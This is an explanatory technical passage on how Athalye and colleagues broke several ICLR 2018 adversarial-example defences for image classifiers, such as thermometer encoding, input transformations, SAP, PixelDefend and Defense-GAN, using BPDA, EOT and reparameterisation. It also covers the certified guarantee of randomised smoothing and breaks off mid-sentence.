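Defensive distillation and one-step training masked gradients by accident, through what the network learned, but many later defences masked them through their design. These defences appeared to withstand iterative attacks such as PGD, which had become a standard test by then. To check whether they did, Athalye and colleagues examined nine of the 13 defence papers accepted at ICLR 2018, choosing all those that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without a proof. They left out the others, including two papers on certified defences and one on ensemble adversarial training that claimed robustness only to black-box attackers.

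### Nine defences, each under its own threat model

Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence using a data set and perturbation bound for which its designers had claimed robustness. If a paper covered MNIST and a harder data set, they tested only the harder one. Their attacker knew the model's weights and the whole defence. If the defence was randomised, the attacker knew the distribution of the random values but not the values drawn.

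Athalye and colleagues ran PGD for l-infinity bounds and the Carlini-Wagner attack for l2 bounds, using between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as the attack needed to converge. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used the full test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet they drew 1,000 images and gave each a random target label. They first reproduced the original claims using the weaker attacks that the designers had tried, and they showed their results to the designers. This makes it less likely that the low accuracies came from errors in reproducing a defence.

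Seven of the nine methods had obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows necessarily from the design. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The usual cause is a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, but numerical errors can have the same effect.
- Stochastic gradients change with the defence's random choices, so a gradient computed for one draw can mislead an attacker about the next.
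- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in a loop. The attacker has to differentiate through every pass, and the product of so many factors shrinks towards zero or grows out of control.

The table gives the accuracy that remained under their attacks. Its l2 bounds are normalised by the number of pixels.

| Method | What it does | Data set | Bound | Accuracy | Obfuscated gradients |
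|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of 0s and 1s | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 0% | Shattered |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | Flags inputs by their distances to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 5% | Shattered |
| Image transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | ImageNet | 0.005 (l2) | 0% | Shattered, some also stochastic |
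| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units in the network | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 0% | Stochastic |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | ImageNet | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 0% | Stochastic |
| PixelDefend | Purifies the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 9% | Vanishing or exploding |
| Defense-GAN | Purifies with a different generative model | MNIST | 0.005 (l2) | 55% | Vanishing or exploding |
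| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 47% | None found |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on another network's adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (l-infinity) | 15% | None found |

Athalye and colleagues count six methods as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN as partially circumvented. "Completely" slightly overstates the attacks' success, since PixelDefend, one of the six, kept 9% accuracy. Several designers had also proposed combining their defence with adversarial training, and for those the table shows results for the defence alone.

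The two methods whose claims held up both train on adversarial examples. Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy, in line with what Mądry and colleagues had reported. Athalye and colleagues add that it is hard to carry out on ImageNet and that training against l-infinity perturbations gives only limited robustness to other kinds. Cascade adversarial training first trains one network and computes iterative adversarial examples on it. It then trains a second network on those examples and on one-step examples, which take little compute, and keeps the logits for clean and altered images close together. Its claim held up because its designers had run a strong attack themselves and reported only about 16% accuracy at a bound of 0.015, where ordinary adversarial training keeps more than 70%.

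### A stand-in for the missing derivative

To attack shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence passes an image x through a preprocessor g before classifying it. Write L(u) for the loss when the classifier receives the image u. By the chain rule, the gradient an attacker wants is

∇ₓ L(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

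J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g, which gives how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. The second factor is the classifier's own gradient. The problem comes entirely from J. If g rounds pixel values, J is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product.

A preprocessor of this type is supposed to return nearly the same picture, because otherwise the classifier would start getting clean images wrong. So g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can replace J with the derivative of the identity function, which is the identity matrix:

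∇ₓ L(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

The attacker runs the image through the real preprocessor, computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image, and uses that gradient to update the unprocessed image. This special case was already known as the straight-through estimator, from work on training networks with discrete steps.

Rounding has a derivative of 0 between its jumps, but its average slope is 1, because the rounded value goes from 0 to 1 as the pixel does. An attacker needs this average slope for a step long enough to cross a jump, and can get it by using 1, the derivative of the identity, in place of 0.

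Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels. Two neighbouring levels are 0.429 and 0.571, and the rounding switches between them at 0.5. A pixel of 0.52 becomes 0.571. Suppose also that the classifier's loss would rise if it received a darker pixel. Ordinary PGD computes a gradient of zero and leaves the pixel where it is. BPDA uses the gradient at 0.571, so the attacker darkens the pixel, and three steps of 0.008 take it to 0.512, 0.504 and 0.496. After the third step, the rounded value drops to 0.429. The attacker has moved the pixel by 0.024, within a bound of 0.031, but the defence has turned this into a change of 0.143 at the classifier's input, about six times as large.

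The general method covers defences that are nothing like the identity, and steps anywhere in the network. Let q be a layer with no useful derivative, and let v be the value that enters it. The attacker chooses a differentiable function s that behaves roughly like q and then:

1. runs the whole network forwards with the real layer q, recording the loss and the output u = q(v);
2. computes the gradient of the loss backwards as far as u, in the ordinary way;
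3. multiplies that gradient by the derivatives of s at v, where the derivatives of q should go;
4. continues backwards to the pixels and takes a step.

The stand-in appears only in step 3. If the attacker also used s on the forward pass, the attack would be a correct gradient attack on a network without the defence, and the examples it found might not survive the real q. With q on the forward pass, the attacker measures the loss of the defended network and takes each classifier gradient at an input the classifier would really receive. An imprecise step then does limited damage, because the next one starts from the defence's actual output. Athalye and colleagues tried the stand-in on both passes. This version of the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

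An attack using BPDA needs more steps than one using exact gradients, because each step is inexact. It also isn't guaranteed to work, since a badly chosen substitute for a layer can give the wrong gradient direction at every step. Attackers can use BPDA on differentiable layers too, when the layer's true gradient doesn't help the attack.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, aimed to break the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding therefore replaces each pixel value with a row of 0s and 1s. With l levels, entry k of the row for a pixel value x is

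τ(x)_k = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1 to l

With ten levels, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. A pixel value of 0.66 exceeds the first six, so its encoding is 1111110000. The encoding is named for the 1s, which rise and fall like the liquid in a thermometer. Because the network can weight each entry separately, it no longer has to treat a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 like a rise from 0.6 to 0.7.

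The encoding is constant between thresholds, so its derivative is zero there and gradient descent on the pixels can't start. Buckman and colleagues therefore built an attack, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), that searches over the discrete encodings. They also used it for adversarial training, with seven steps per image, and reported that the resulting model raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%.

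Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding on the backward pass with

τ̂(x)_k = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For the pixel of 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06 for the first six entries and 0 for the other four. Rounding these values up gives 1111110000, which matches the encoding. Their paper states that rounding τ̂ down recovers it, but all ten values are below 1, so rounding down would give 0000000000. The error doesn't affect the attack as they describe it, because the forward pass uses the real encoding and the backward pass uses only the slope of τ̂.

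That slope is 1 for every entry that is currently 1 and 0 for the rest, so the attacker's gradient for the pixel is the sum of the loss gradients for its first six entries. This is crude, because only the entry nearest its threshold can change. Under a bound of 0.031, a pixel of 0.66 can move only between 0.629 and 0.691, which crosses no threshold and leaves its encoding unchanged. A pixel of 0.62 has the same encoding but is close enough to the threshold at 0.6 to cross it. If the gradient points down, three steps of 0.008 bring the pixel to 0.596 and change its encoding to 1111100000, which switches one of the network's inputs from 1 to 0. With ten levels, slightly more than half of pixel values are close enough to a threshold for this to happen.

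The stand-in also approximates the encoding's values poorly, giving 0.06 in one place where the encoding gives 1. The network was trained only on 0s and 1s, which may be why the attack worked so much less well when it used the stand-in on both passes.

| CIFAR-10 network | Bound | LS-PGA | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, ordinary training | 0.015 | not given | 1% |
| Thermometer encoding, ordinary training | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
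| Thermometer encoding, trained against LS-PGA | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |

Thermometer encoding without adversarial training brought no measurable benefit over a standard network. The accuracy of a network that combined the two fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% achieved by adversarial training on ordinary pixels, so adding the encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust.

Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the attack used in training. LS-PGA was comparatively weak, so the network learned to handle the images LS-PGA could find but was not trained on the ones BPDA found later. One-step adversarial training had failed in a similar way, except that there the network had learned to make a working attack fail, whereas thermometer encoding ruled out the ordinary gradient attack from the start.

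In Buckman and colleagues' own results, a transfer attack did more damage than a white-box one, the same pattern that had exposed the weakness of one-step training. Adversarial examples computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, LS-PGA, reduced it only to 80%.

### Five ways to transform an image

Thermometer encoding shattered gradients as a side effect, but Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, deliberately looked for transformations that an attacker could not differentiate. They argued that a strong transformation should be non-differentiable and random. Median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, is probably a weak remedy in their view because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They also listed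 it as a disadvantage of adversarial training that the resulting network is differentiable and therefore open to the usual attacks.

They tested five transformations on ImageNet, mostly with a ResNet-50 network.

| Transformation | What happens to the image | How Athalye and colleagues attacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | The classifier labels 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels, each enlarged to 224 × 224, and averages its predictions | EOT |
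| Bit-depth reduction | Pixel values are limited to 3 bits, or eight levels | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | The image is compressed at quality 75 out of 100 | BPDA with the identity |
| Total variance minimisation | A solver rebuilds the image from a random half of its pixels | BPDA and EOT |
| Image quilting | Small patches from clean images replace the original ones | BPDA and EOT |

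EOT, or Expectation over Transformation, averages the gradient over many draws of the defence's randomness.

The first three transformations were already in use, and Guo and colleagues treated them as simple baselines. Total variance minimisation discards each pixel with probability 0.5 and looks for the simplest image z that agrees with those that remain:

min over z of ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

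M is 1 for a kept pixel and 0 for a discarded one, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and λ is 0.03. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of 0.50, 0.53, 0.50, 0.53 has a total variation of 0.09, and flattening it to 0.515 reduces this to zero while moving each pixel by only 0.015. Flattening a real edge, say from 0.2 to 0.8, would also lower the total variation but move the kept pixels much further. The solver therefore tends to preserve strong edges and remove faint, busy patterns, which adversarial perturbations usually resemble.

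Image quilting goes further and replaces all the original pixels with ones that no attacker has altered. Guo and colleagues cut a million patches of 5 × 5 pixels from ImageNet training images. For each patch of the incoming image, the defence picks either the closest match in this collection or a random one of the ten closest. It then joins the chosen patches along seams that hide the edges.

Guo and colleagues first applied the transformations to a network trained on ordinary images, which labelled 76% of clean images correctly. Under attack, cropping kept 40–60% accuracy, and total variance minimisation and quilting kept 30–40%. They then retrained the network on transformed images and tested it on adversarial examples computed for the original network. In this transfer test, quilting stopped 80–90% of the attacks. Finally, they computed new adversarial examples using the weights of the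 retrained networks. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression did badly, but the other three transformations still did fairly well. At a perturbation size of 0.06, on a scale explained below, cropping kept 41–50% accuracy against the four attacks, total variance minimisation 31–48% and quilting 31–40%.

Even in that last test, the attacker had the network's weights but did not know that any transformation was in place, and so computed gradients as if the image went straight into the network. This amounts to using the identity on both passes, a version of the attack that Athalye and colleagues had found far less effective than BPDA. The figures of 31–50% therefore measure how often perturbations made for an undefended network still work after a transformation, which is close to a transfer test. The results for total variance minimisation fit this reading, since single-step FGSM left 31% accuracy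 and its iterative version 41%, and one-step examples often transfer better than iterative ones.

The same limitation affects Guo and colleagues' comparison with ensemble adversarial training. The DeepFool attack, which steps towards a linear estimate of the nearest decision boundary, left the network trained by Tramèr and colleagues with only 1.84% accuracy, while the transformations kept 35–45%. But ensemble adversarial training has no secret part, so its attacker knew the whole defence. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this difference favoured their method.

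Guo and colleagues never tested an attacker who knew about the transformation, which raises a question about Athalye and colleagues' claim that they attacked every defence under the threat model its designers had set. But Guo and colleagues wrote that they wanted defences that remain effective when the attacker has information about the strategy, and that randomness and non-differentiability make an attack difficult even for someone who knows both the network and the transformation. BPDA with EOT tests that argument directly. It doesn't contradict the accuracies they measured, which were against a less informed attacker.

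### What the attacks did to the transformations

The attack works against bit-depth reduction as it does in the rounding example above. JPEG compression also rounds values, but these are the strengths of wave patterns within small blocks of the image instead of single pixels, and it too returns a picture close to the original. Cropping and enlarging an image have ordinary derivatives, so against cropping the attacker needs only the average gradient over many crops.

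An attacker can influence which clean patches quilting selects, although the defence looks harder to attack because the attacker's pixels never reach the classifier. The patches are a fixed set of options, like the eight brightness levels, but there are a million of them. The classifier's gradient at the quilted image indicates how each region should change to raise the loss. If the attacker moves the incoming image in that direction, some patches will eventually have a different nearest neighbour, and the classifier will receive an arrangement of clean pixels that favours the attacker. Quilting chooses randomly among the ten closest patches, which the attacker can account for by averaging the gradient over several draws.

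Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the original result on another network, Inception v3. The best transformations kept accuracy above 60% at the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues had considered. At the same size, the attack by Athalye and colleagues produced the chosen wrong label on every image and reduced accuracy for the strongest defence to 0%.

Guo and colleagues measure a perturbation by dividing its l2 size by that of the image, and the smallest value on this scale was 0.01. Athalye and colleagues convert this to a root-mean-square change per pixel, which they give as 0.05 in their text but 0.005 in their table. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an attack with a step size of 0.03 has a value of 0.075 on their scale, so 0.01 should correspond to a change of roughly 0.004 per pixel. The table is therefore almost certainly right, and the attack changed a typical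 pixel by about one of 255 intensity levels.

Athalye and colleagues concede that they broke the transformations only individually, not in combination. Guo and colleagues had got their best results by combining cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting, which raised accuracy against DeepFool to 51.51% in the test with the retrained networks. Athalye and colleagues generally expect combining defences to add little, unless someone can explain why each defence covers the others' weaknesses. Nothing about these three transformations suggests such an explanation, since the same two attack techniques apply to all of them. Combining them therefore presumably adds little, but the attacks did not test this.

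Athalye and colleagues report in a footnote that the quilting defence's designers suggested it may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how the quilting works. The patch collection could be the secret, since a defender can easily replace it by cutting new patches. However, Athalye and colleagues do not report testing whether queries would reveal it. An attacker could also build substitute collections from other photographs and find a perturbation that works against many of them, hoping it also works against the hidden one. This limits the claim to a threat model in which the defence remains largely untested.

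### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, wanted to describe the regions where adversarial examples lie. Their measure, LID, depends on the distances r₁ to r_k from an input to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of clean examples:

LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ log(r_i / r_k) ]

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is high when a point's nearest neighbours are all almost equally far away, as they tend to be in a space with many dimensions. With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, LID is about 1.4, and at distances 3.6, 3.8 and 4 it is about 19. Ma and colleagues computed LID from the outputs of each layer of the network. They found that it was much higher for adversarial examples from existing attacks than for ordinary inputs, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart.

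Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant LID as a defence, so it is harsh to count it among the seven methods with obfuscated gradients. However, Ma and colleagues had argued that the detector was hard to evade, because the Carlini-Wagner attack failed every time when they added a penalty for high LID. That attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so a success rate of zero suggests that the search got stuck. Athalye and colleagues traced the problem to the neighbours used to compute LID. The gradient shows how to change the distances to the current neighbours, but the input may have different neighbours after a step.

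They avoided the LID calculation by attacking the classifier as if there were no detector, continuing until it gave the wrong label with high confidence. At a bound of 0.015, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the adversarial examples as benign, compared with 98% of clean images. About 95% of the attacks therefore got past both the classifier and the detector. This may be where the 5% in the study's table comes from, although the table gives a bound of 0.031. A high LID seems more characteristic of the attacks that Ma and colleagues had examined than of adversarial examples in general.

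## Randomised networks and generative purifiers at ICLR 2018

Of the other four ICLR 2018 defences with obfuscated gradients, stochastic activation pruning and random resizing have stochastic gradients, while PixelDefend and Defense-GAN have vanishing ones. Athalye and colleagues averaged the stochastic gradients and found ways around the long computations that make gradients vanish. However, the version of stochastic activation pruning they attacked contained a mistake, and a correct version later needed a different attack.

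### Averaging over random draws

Let t be one draw of a defence's random choices, such as an image size or a set of switched-off units, and let L(x; t) be the loss on image x under that draw. An attacker can use the gradient of L(x; t) to raise the loss for that one draw, but the defence makes a new draw when it classifies the finished image.

The attacker needs an image with a high loss on average:

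F(x) = E over t of L(x; t)

If there are N possible draws with probabilities p₁ to p_N, this average is the sum of pᵢ · L(x; tᵢ). The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so as long as the probabilities don't depend on x,

∇F(x) = Σ pᵢ · ∇L(x; tᵢ) = E over t of ∇L(x; t)

The gradient of the average loss is therefore the average of the gradients. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) estimates this average by running the defence k times on the same image, computing a gradient each time and taking the mean. Anish Athalye and others introduced the method in 2017 to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints.

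Suppose the average gradient for one pixel is +0.2, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.6. One draw has the wrong sign 37% of the time. The mean of ten draws has a standard deviation of 0.6/√10, or 0.19, and has the wrong sign 15% of the time. A one-step attack that uses one draw moves more than a third of such pixels the wrong way and cannot correct them later. An iterative attack with fresh draws at every step also averages across steps, so a few draws per step can be enough.

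### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treated attack and defence as a game in which each side does best by choosing its moves at random. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomises an already trained network by setting some of each layer's activations, the outputs of its units, to zero. Large activations are more likely to survive. For a layer with activations h₁ to h_m, SAP computes

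p_j = |h_j| / Σ |h_k|

It then draws r times from these probabilities, with replacement, and keeps every activation that it has drawn at least once. The chance of keeping activation j is

q_j = 1 − (1 − p_j)^r

SAP divides each surviving activation by q_j, so that its average over many runs equals the original value.

In a layer with activations 5, 3, 1 and 1, if r is 4, the activation of 5 has a 94% chance of surviving and each activation of 1 has a 34% chance. SAP divides a surviving 1 by its survival probability, 0.344, which gives 2.9. On average, SAP removes 1.6 of the four activations. If r is 8, it removes only 0.9, and the network behaves more like the original. Dhillon and colleagues recommended setting r to the width of the layer and averaging the network's output over several runs.

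Athalye and colleagues criticised the original evaluation for taking only a single gradient step and argued that a gradient from one random draw is ineffective. The March 2018 version of the SAP paper does not fit that description, because its one-step attack averages 100 draws and it also includes an iterative attack with ten draws per step. However, the iterative attack was very short. It moved each pixel by one intensity level per step and took only as many steps as the perturbation bound had levels. The table gives the resulting accuracies on CIFAR-10.

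| Network attacked | Source of the gradients | No attack | Bound 1/255 | Bound 2/255 | Bound 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended network | 89.8% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| SAP | SAP, ten draws per step | 83.3% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| SAP | Undefended network | 83.3% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

At a bound of 4/255, an attacker who ignored SAP reduced accuracy to 50.8%, while one who took it into account reduced it only to 76.7%. The better-informed attack was therefore missing adversarial examples. Dhillon and colleagues reported the difference and attributed it to the noise and heavy computation involved in attacking SAP directly. A single backward pass for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight GPUs, so 100 draws took more than half an hour.

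Athalye and colleagues ran a much longer attack with ten draws per step. They also had to fix a numerical fault, because dividing by values of q_j close to zero made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9% at a bound of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

A randomised network may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so they added a stricter test, in which an attack succeeded only if the network gave a wrong label ten times out of ten. Accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%. An image that fools the network on 90% of runs passes this test only 35% of the time, so most of their adversarial examples must have worked on nearly every run.

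These results turned out to apply to a weakened version of SAP. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020), written jointly by a designer of SAP and one of its attackers, explains that the re-implementation did not average the output over several runs. Pruning reduces clean accuracy more without averaging, so Carlini had doubled r to restore the published figure of about 83%. A larger r means less pruning, as in the four-activation example.

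Dhillon and Carlini restored the recommended r, averaged 100 runs per image and repeated the attack. The attack now produced the chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the images at a bound of 0.031, even with more than 10,000 steps. Adversarial examples computed on the undefended network succeeded on 70%, so gradient masking was part of the reason the attack often failed. They then used BPDA, keeping the pruning on the forward pass but computing the gradient as if there were no pruning. This reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%.

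The original conclusion about SAP therefore stands, but it rests on the 2020 attack, not on the 9% and 0% from 2018. Averaging may have failed partly because ten draws were too few for the heavier pruning. SAP's probabilities also depend on the activations, and therefore on the image, which breaks the assumption behind exchanging gradient and expectation. An average of ordinary gradients can then be wrong however many draws it includes. Dhillon and Carlini did not test these explanations, and they warn that BPDA often makes an attack worse unless the attacker applies it carefully. They found the mistake only because both teams had released their code.

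### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, randomised the image instead of the network. Their defence resizes a 299 × 299 pixel ImageNet picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side, then places it at a random position on a black 331 × 331 square. An image of side s can go in (332 − s)² positions, which gives 12,528 patterns (combinations of size and position). The defence needs no retraining, and with it Inception v3 still correctly labelled 97.3% of the clean images in a test set that it had labelled perfectly without the defence.

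They tested three attackers who knew different amounts about the defence. One didn't know about the randomisation, another computed gradients for one fixed pattern, and the strongest tried to fool an ensemble of 21 fixed patterns at once. The defence then chose its own pattern at random. The table gives the accuracy of the defended Inception v3.

| Attack | Unaware of the defence | One fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
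|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, bound of 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

FGSM, the one-step attack, did the most damage, but the comparison is uneven. It uses the full perturbation bound on every image, whereas DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that works. Their adversarial examples lie just across the decision boundary, so a slight shift of the image can move them back. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues limited the image to four possible positions and computed Carlini-Wagner examples to fool the network at three of them. The network still labelled 70.2% correctly at the fourth. This is good evidence that minimal perturbations are fragile, but an attacker who is allowed larger perturbations has no reason to use minimal ones.

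Xie and colleagues acknowledged that the strongest attacker would consider every pattern, but called this "computationally impossible" and doubted that such an attack would converge. EOT needs only a random sample of the 12,528 patterns at each step, which avoids the slow work of processing them all. The error in an average gradient estimated from a sample depends on how much the gradients vary and how many the attacker draws, and hardly at all on how many patterns exist. An attack that draws ten new patterns per step for 1,000 steps processes 10,000 patterned images, less than one pass through the full set.

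Athalye and colleagues found that the ensemble attack had overfitted to its 21 patterns. Their attack avoids this by changing the patterns at every step, so a perturbation that works only on particular patterns gains nothing at the next step. It produced the chosen wrong label on every image and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even when an image counted as misclassified only if its label was wrong ten times out of ten. They used a bound of 0.031, which is smaller than the bound of 10/255 (0.039) used for the 32.8% result.

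In the 2017 NIPS competition, an ensemble-trained network with the same randomisation in front of it came second among 107 defences, with a normalised score of 0.924 over 156 attacks. The ensemble-trained network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. The randomisation helped considerably against these attacks, but the score does not show how it would fare against an attacker who averages over its patterns.

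### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, based a purifier on the observation that adversarial examples are improbable images. They measured this with a PixelCNN, a generative network that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, row by row:

p(X) = Π p(x_i | x₁, …, x_{i−1})

A PixelCNN trained on clean CIFAR-10 images assigned systematically lower probabilities to adversarial examples than to clean images. Random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations also lowered the probability, but an ordinary classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly. Improbable images therefore don't necessarily cause errors, but making an image more probable might still remove an adversarial perturbation.

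PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within a fixed distance of the input. An exact search is infeasible, so it works greedily. It starts at the top left, uses the PixelCNN to compute the probabilities of all 256 possible values, and picks the most probable one within 16 levels of the input value. It then does the same for the next value, taking into account the ones it has already chosen, and continues through all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

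Under the strongest attack Song and colleagues tried, with a bound of 8/255, an ordinary ResNet had 0% accuracy without PixelDefend and 46% with it. Adding adversarial training on FGSM examples raised accuracy with PixelDefend to 69%, or 70% with a version that leaves probable images unchanged. These attacks calculated gradients through the classifier but not the purifier.

Song and colleagues also tried attacking the purifier and classifier together, using a differentiable version of PixelDefend. This required "unrolling" PixelDefend's loop, which means treating each pass as another layer of one very deep network. If each of 3,072 layers multiplied the gradient by 0.9, about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of it would remain, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. In their experiment the gradients did vanish, and after about ten hours of computation the attack had produced 100 images identical to the originals.

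They took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the combined system are hard to find. They added that gradient methods also fail to optimise the PixelCNN's probability, and that a change that makes an image more probable may have little in common with one that fools a separately trained classifier. But an attack that returns its input unchanged has not searched for adversarial examples, and the failure to optimise the PixelCNN again shows only that gradient methods struggle. The argument about separate training is more relevant to whether adversarial examples exist, but it is only a plausibility argument. They released their code and invited attacks.

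Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead of differentiating through the loop. BPDA suits PixelDefend because the defence's output stays close to its input. At a bound of 0.031, the attack reduced accuracy to 9%. They used a newer version of the PixelCNN because a trained copy was available, so they did not attack exactly the same system. They also combined PixelDefend with the PGD-based adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and found the combination no more robust than adversarial training alone.

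### Defense-GAN and reparameterisation

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, restricted the classifier's input further. A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator G, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image. Their defence trains the generator on clean images and then, for each input x, looks for the closest image that G can produce:

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖²

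The classifier labels G(z*) and never receives x. If G produces only realistic digits, a perturbation that no realistic digit contains should disappear. Defense-GAN searches for z* by gradient descent, usually taking 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, and keeps the best result.

On MNIST, four classifiers kept between 95.6% and 98.9% accuracy under white-box FGSM with a large bound of 0.3, and between 91.6% and 98.9% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Samangouei and colleagues attributed this robustness to the 200-step loop, which an attacker has to unroll. They noted that one classifier's accuracy under FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 steps to 98.8% with 200.

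In their black-box tests, however, FGSM examples computed with the same bound on a substitute model gave lower accuracy than the white-box test for all four classifiers. The classifier that scored 98.8% in the white-box test scored 93.1% and 91.4% against examples from the two substitutes. Against transferred examples, accuracy also eventually fell as they added steps, because a closer fit to the input retains more of the perturbation. So at least part of the improvement from a longer loop probably came from damage to the attacker's gradient.

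Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by reparameterisation. Write g for the projection, so that the defended classifier computes f(g(x)). The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the projection leaves unchanged:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

Setting x = h(z) turns f(g(x)) into f(h(z)), and g drops out of the calculation. For Defense-GAN, h can be the generator itself, because the closest image that G can produce to G(z) is G(z). The attacker then adjusts z to minimise

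‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the image close to the original x, and ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label. The gradient passes through the generator once instead of through hundreds of steps. After 50,000 iterations, which took less than a minute per image, the attack had found adversarial examples among the generator's outputs for every image tested. The average l2 distance, normalised by the number of pixels, was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. Restricting inputs to what the generator can produce therefore makes attacks only slightly harder.

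Yet these images did not fool Defense-GAN as implemented. The attack assumes that g returns G(z) unchanged, as a perfect projection would. Defense-GAN has to search for z from random starting points, in a limited number of steps, on a surface with many local minima. It usually stops at a nearby z′ and gives the classifier G(z′) instead. Because the attack keeps the perturbation small, its images tend to lie close to the decision boundary. If an adversarial digit lies 0.1 beyond the boundary and the search misses it by 0.3, the image that reaches the classifier may well be back on the correct side.

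Improving Defense-GAN's search could therefore make it more vulnerable to this attack. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues describe the principle behind the defence as having 0% accuracy, although the actual system was more accurate. They then attacked the real projection with BPDA, as they had attacked PixelDefend. This reduced accuracy to 55%, using normalised l2 distances of up to 0.0051, or about 4.0 without normalisation. Fooling an ordinary classifier took an average l2 distance of only 1.45.

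The 55% is an upper limit on robust accuracy, since an attack that accounted for where the search ends up could lower it. It also applies only to MNIST, the easiest data set in the study, and Samangouei and colleagues had made no claim for CIFAR-10. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues developed a nearly identical defence at about the same time, found the same weakness and added adversarial training to strengthen the defence.

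### Noise that comes with a proof

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee for randomised smoothing, a defence that also depends on averaging over random draws. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. Suppose the base classifier gives the most common label with probability p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then keeps its label for every perturbation with an l2 size below

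R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

If a classifier has a flat boundary and noise leaves the image on the correct side 90% of the time, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations away, or 0.64 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. An attacker who moves the image that far toward the boundary makes the two labels equally likely. Cohen and his colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary allows a smaller successful perturbation.

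The proof works because adding noise to an image and to a slightly altered copy produces largely the same set of noisy images, so no classifier can treat the two sets very differently. Random resizing instead produces two separate sets, and a classifier can label every image in one correctly and every image in the other wrongly. EOT can estimate the smoothed classifier's gradient, but it can't defeat the guarantee, because the overlap between the noisy sets ensures that no perturbation within the radius changes the label.

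The guarantee has several limits:

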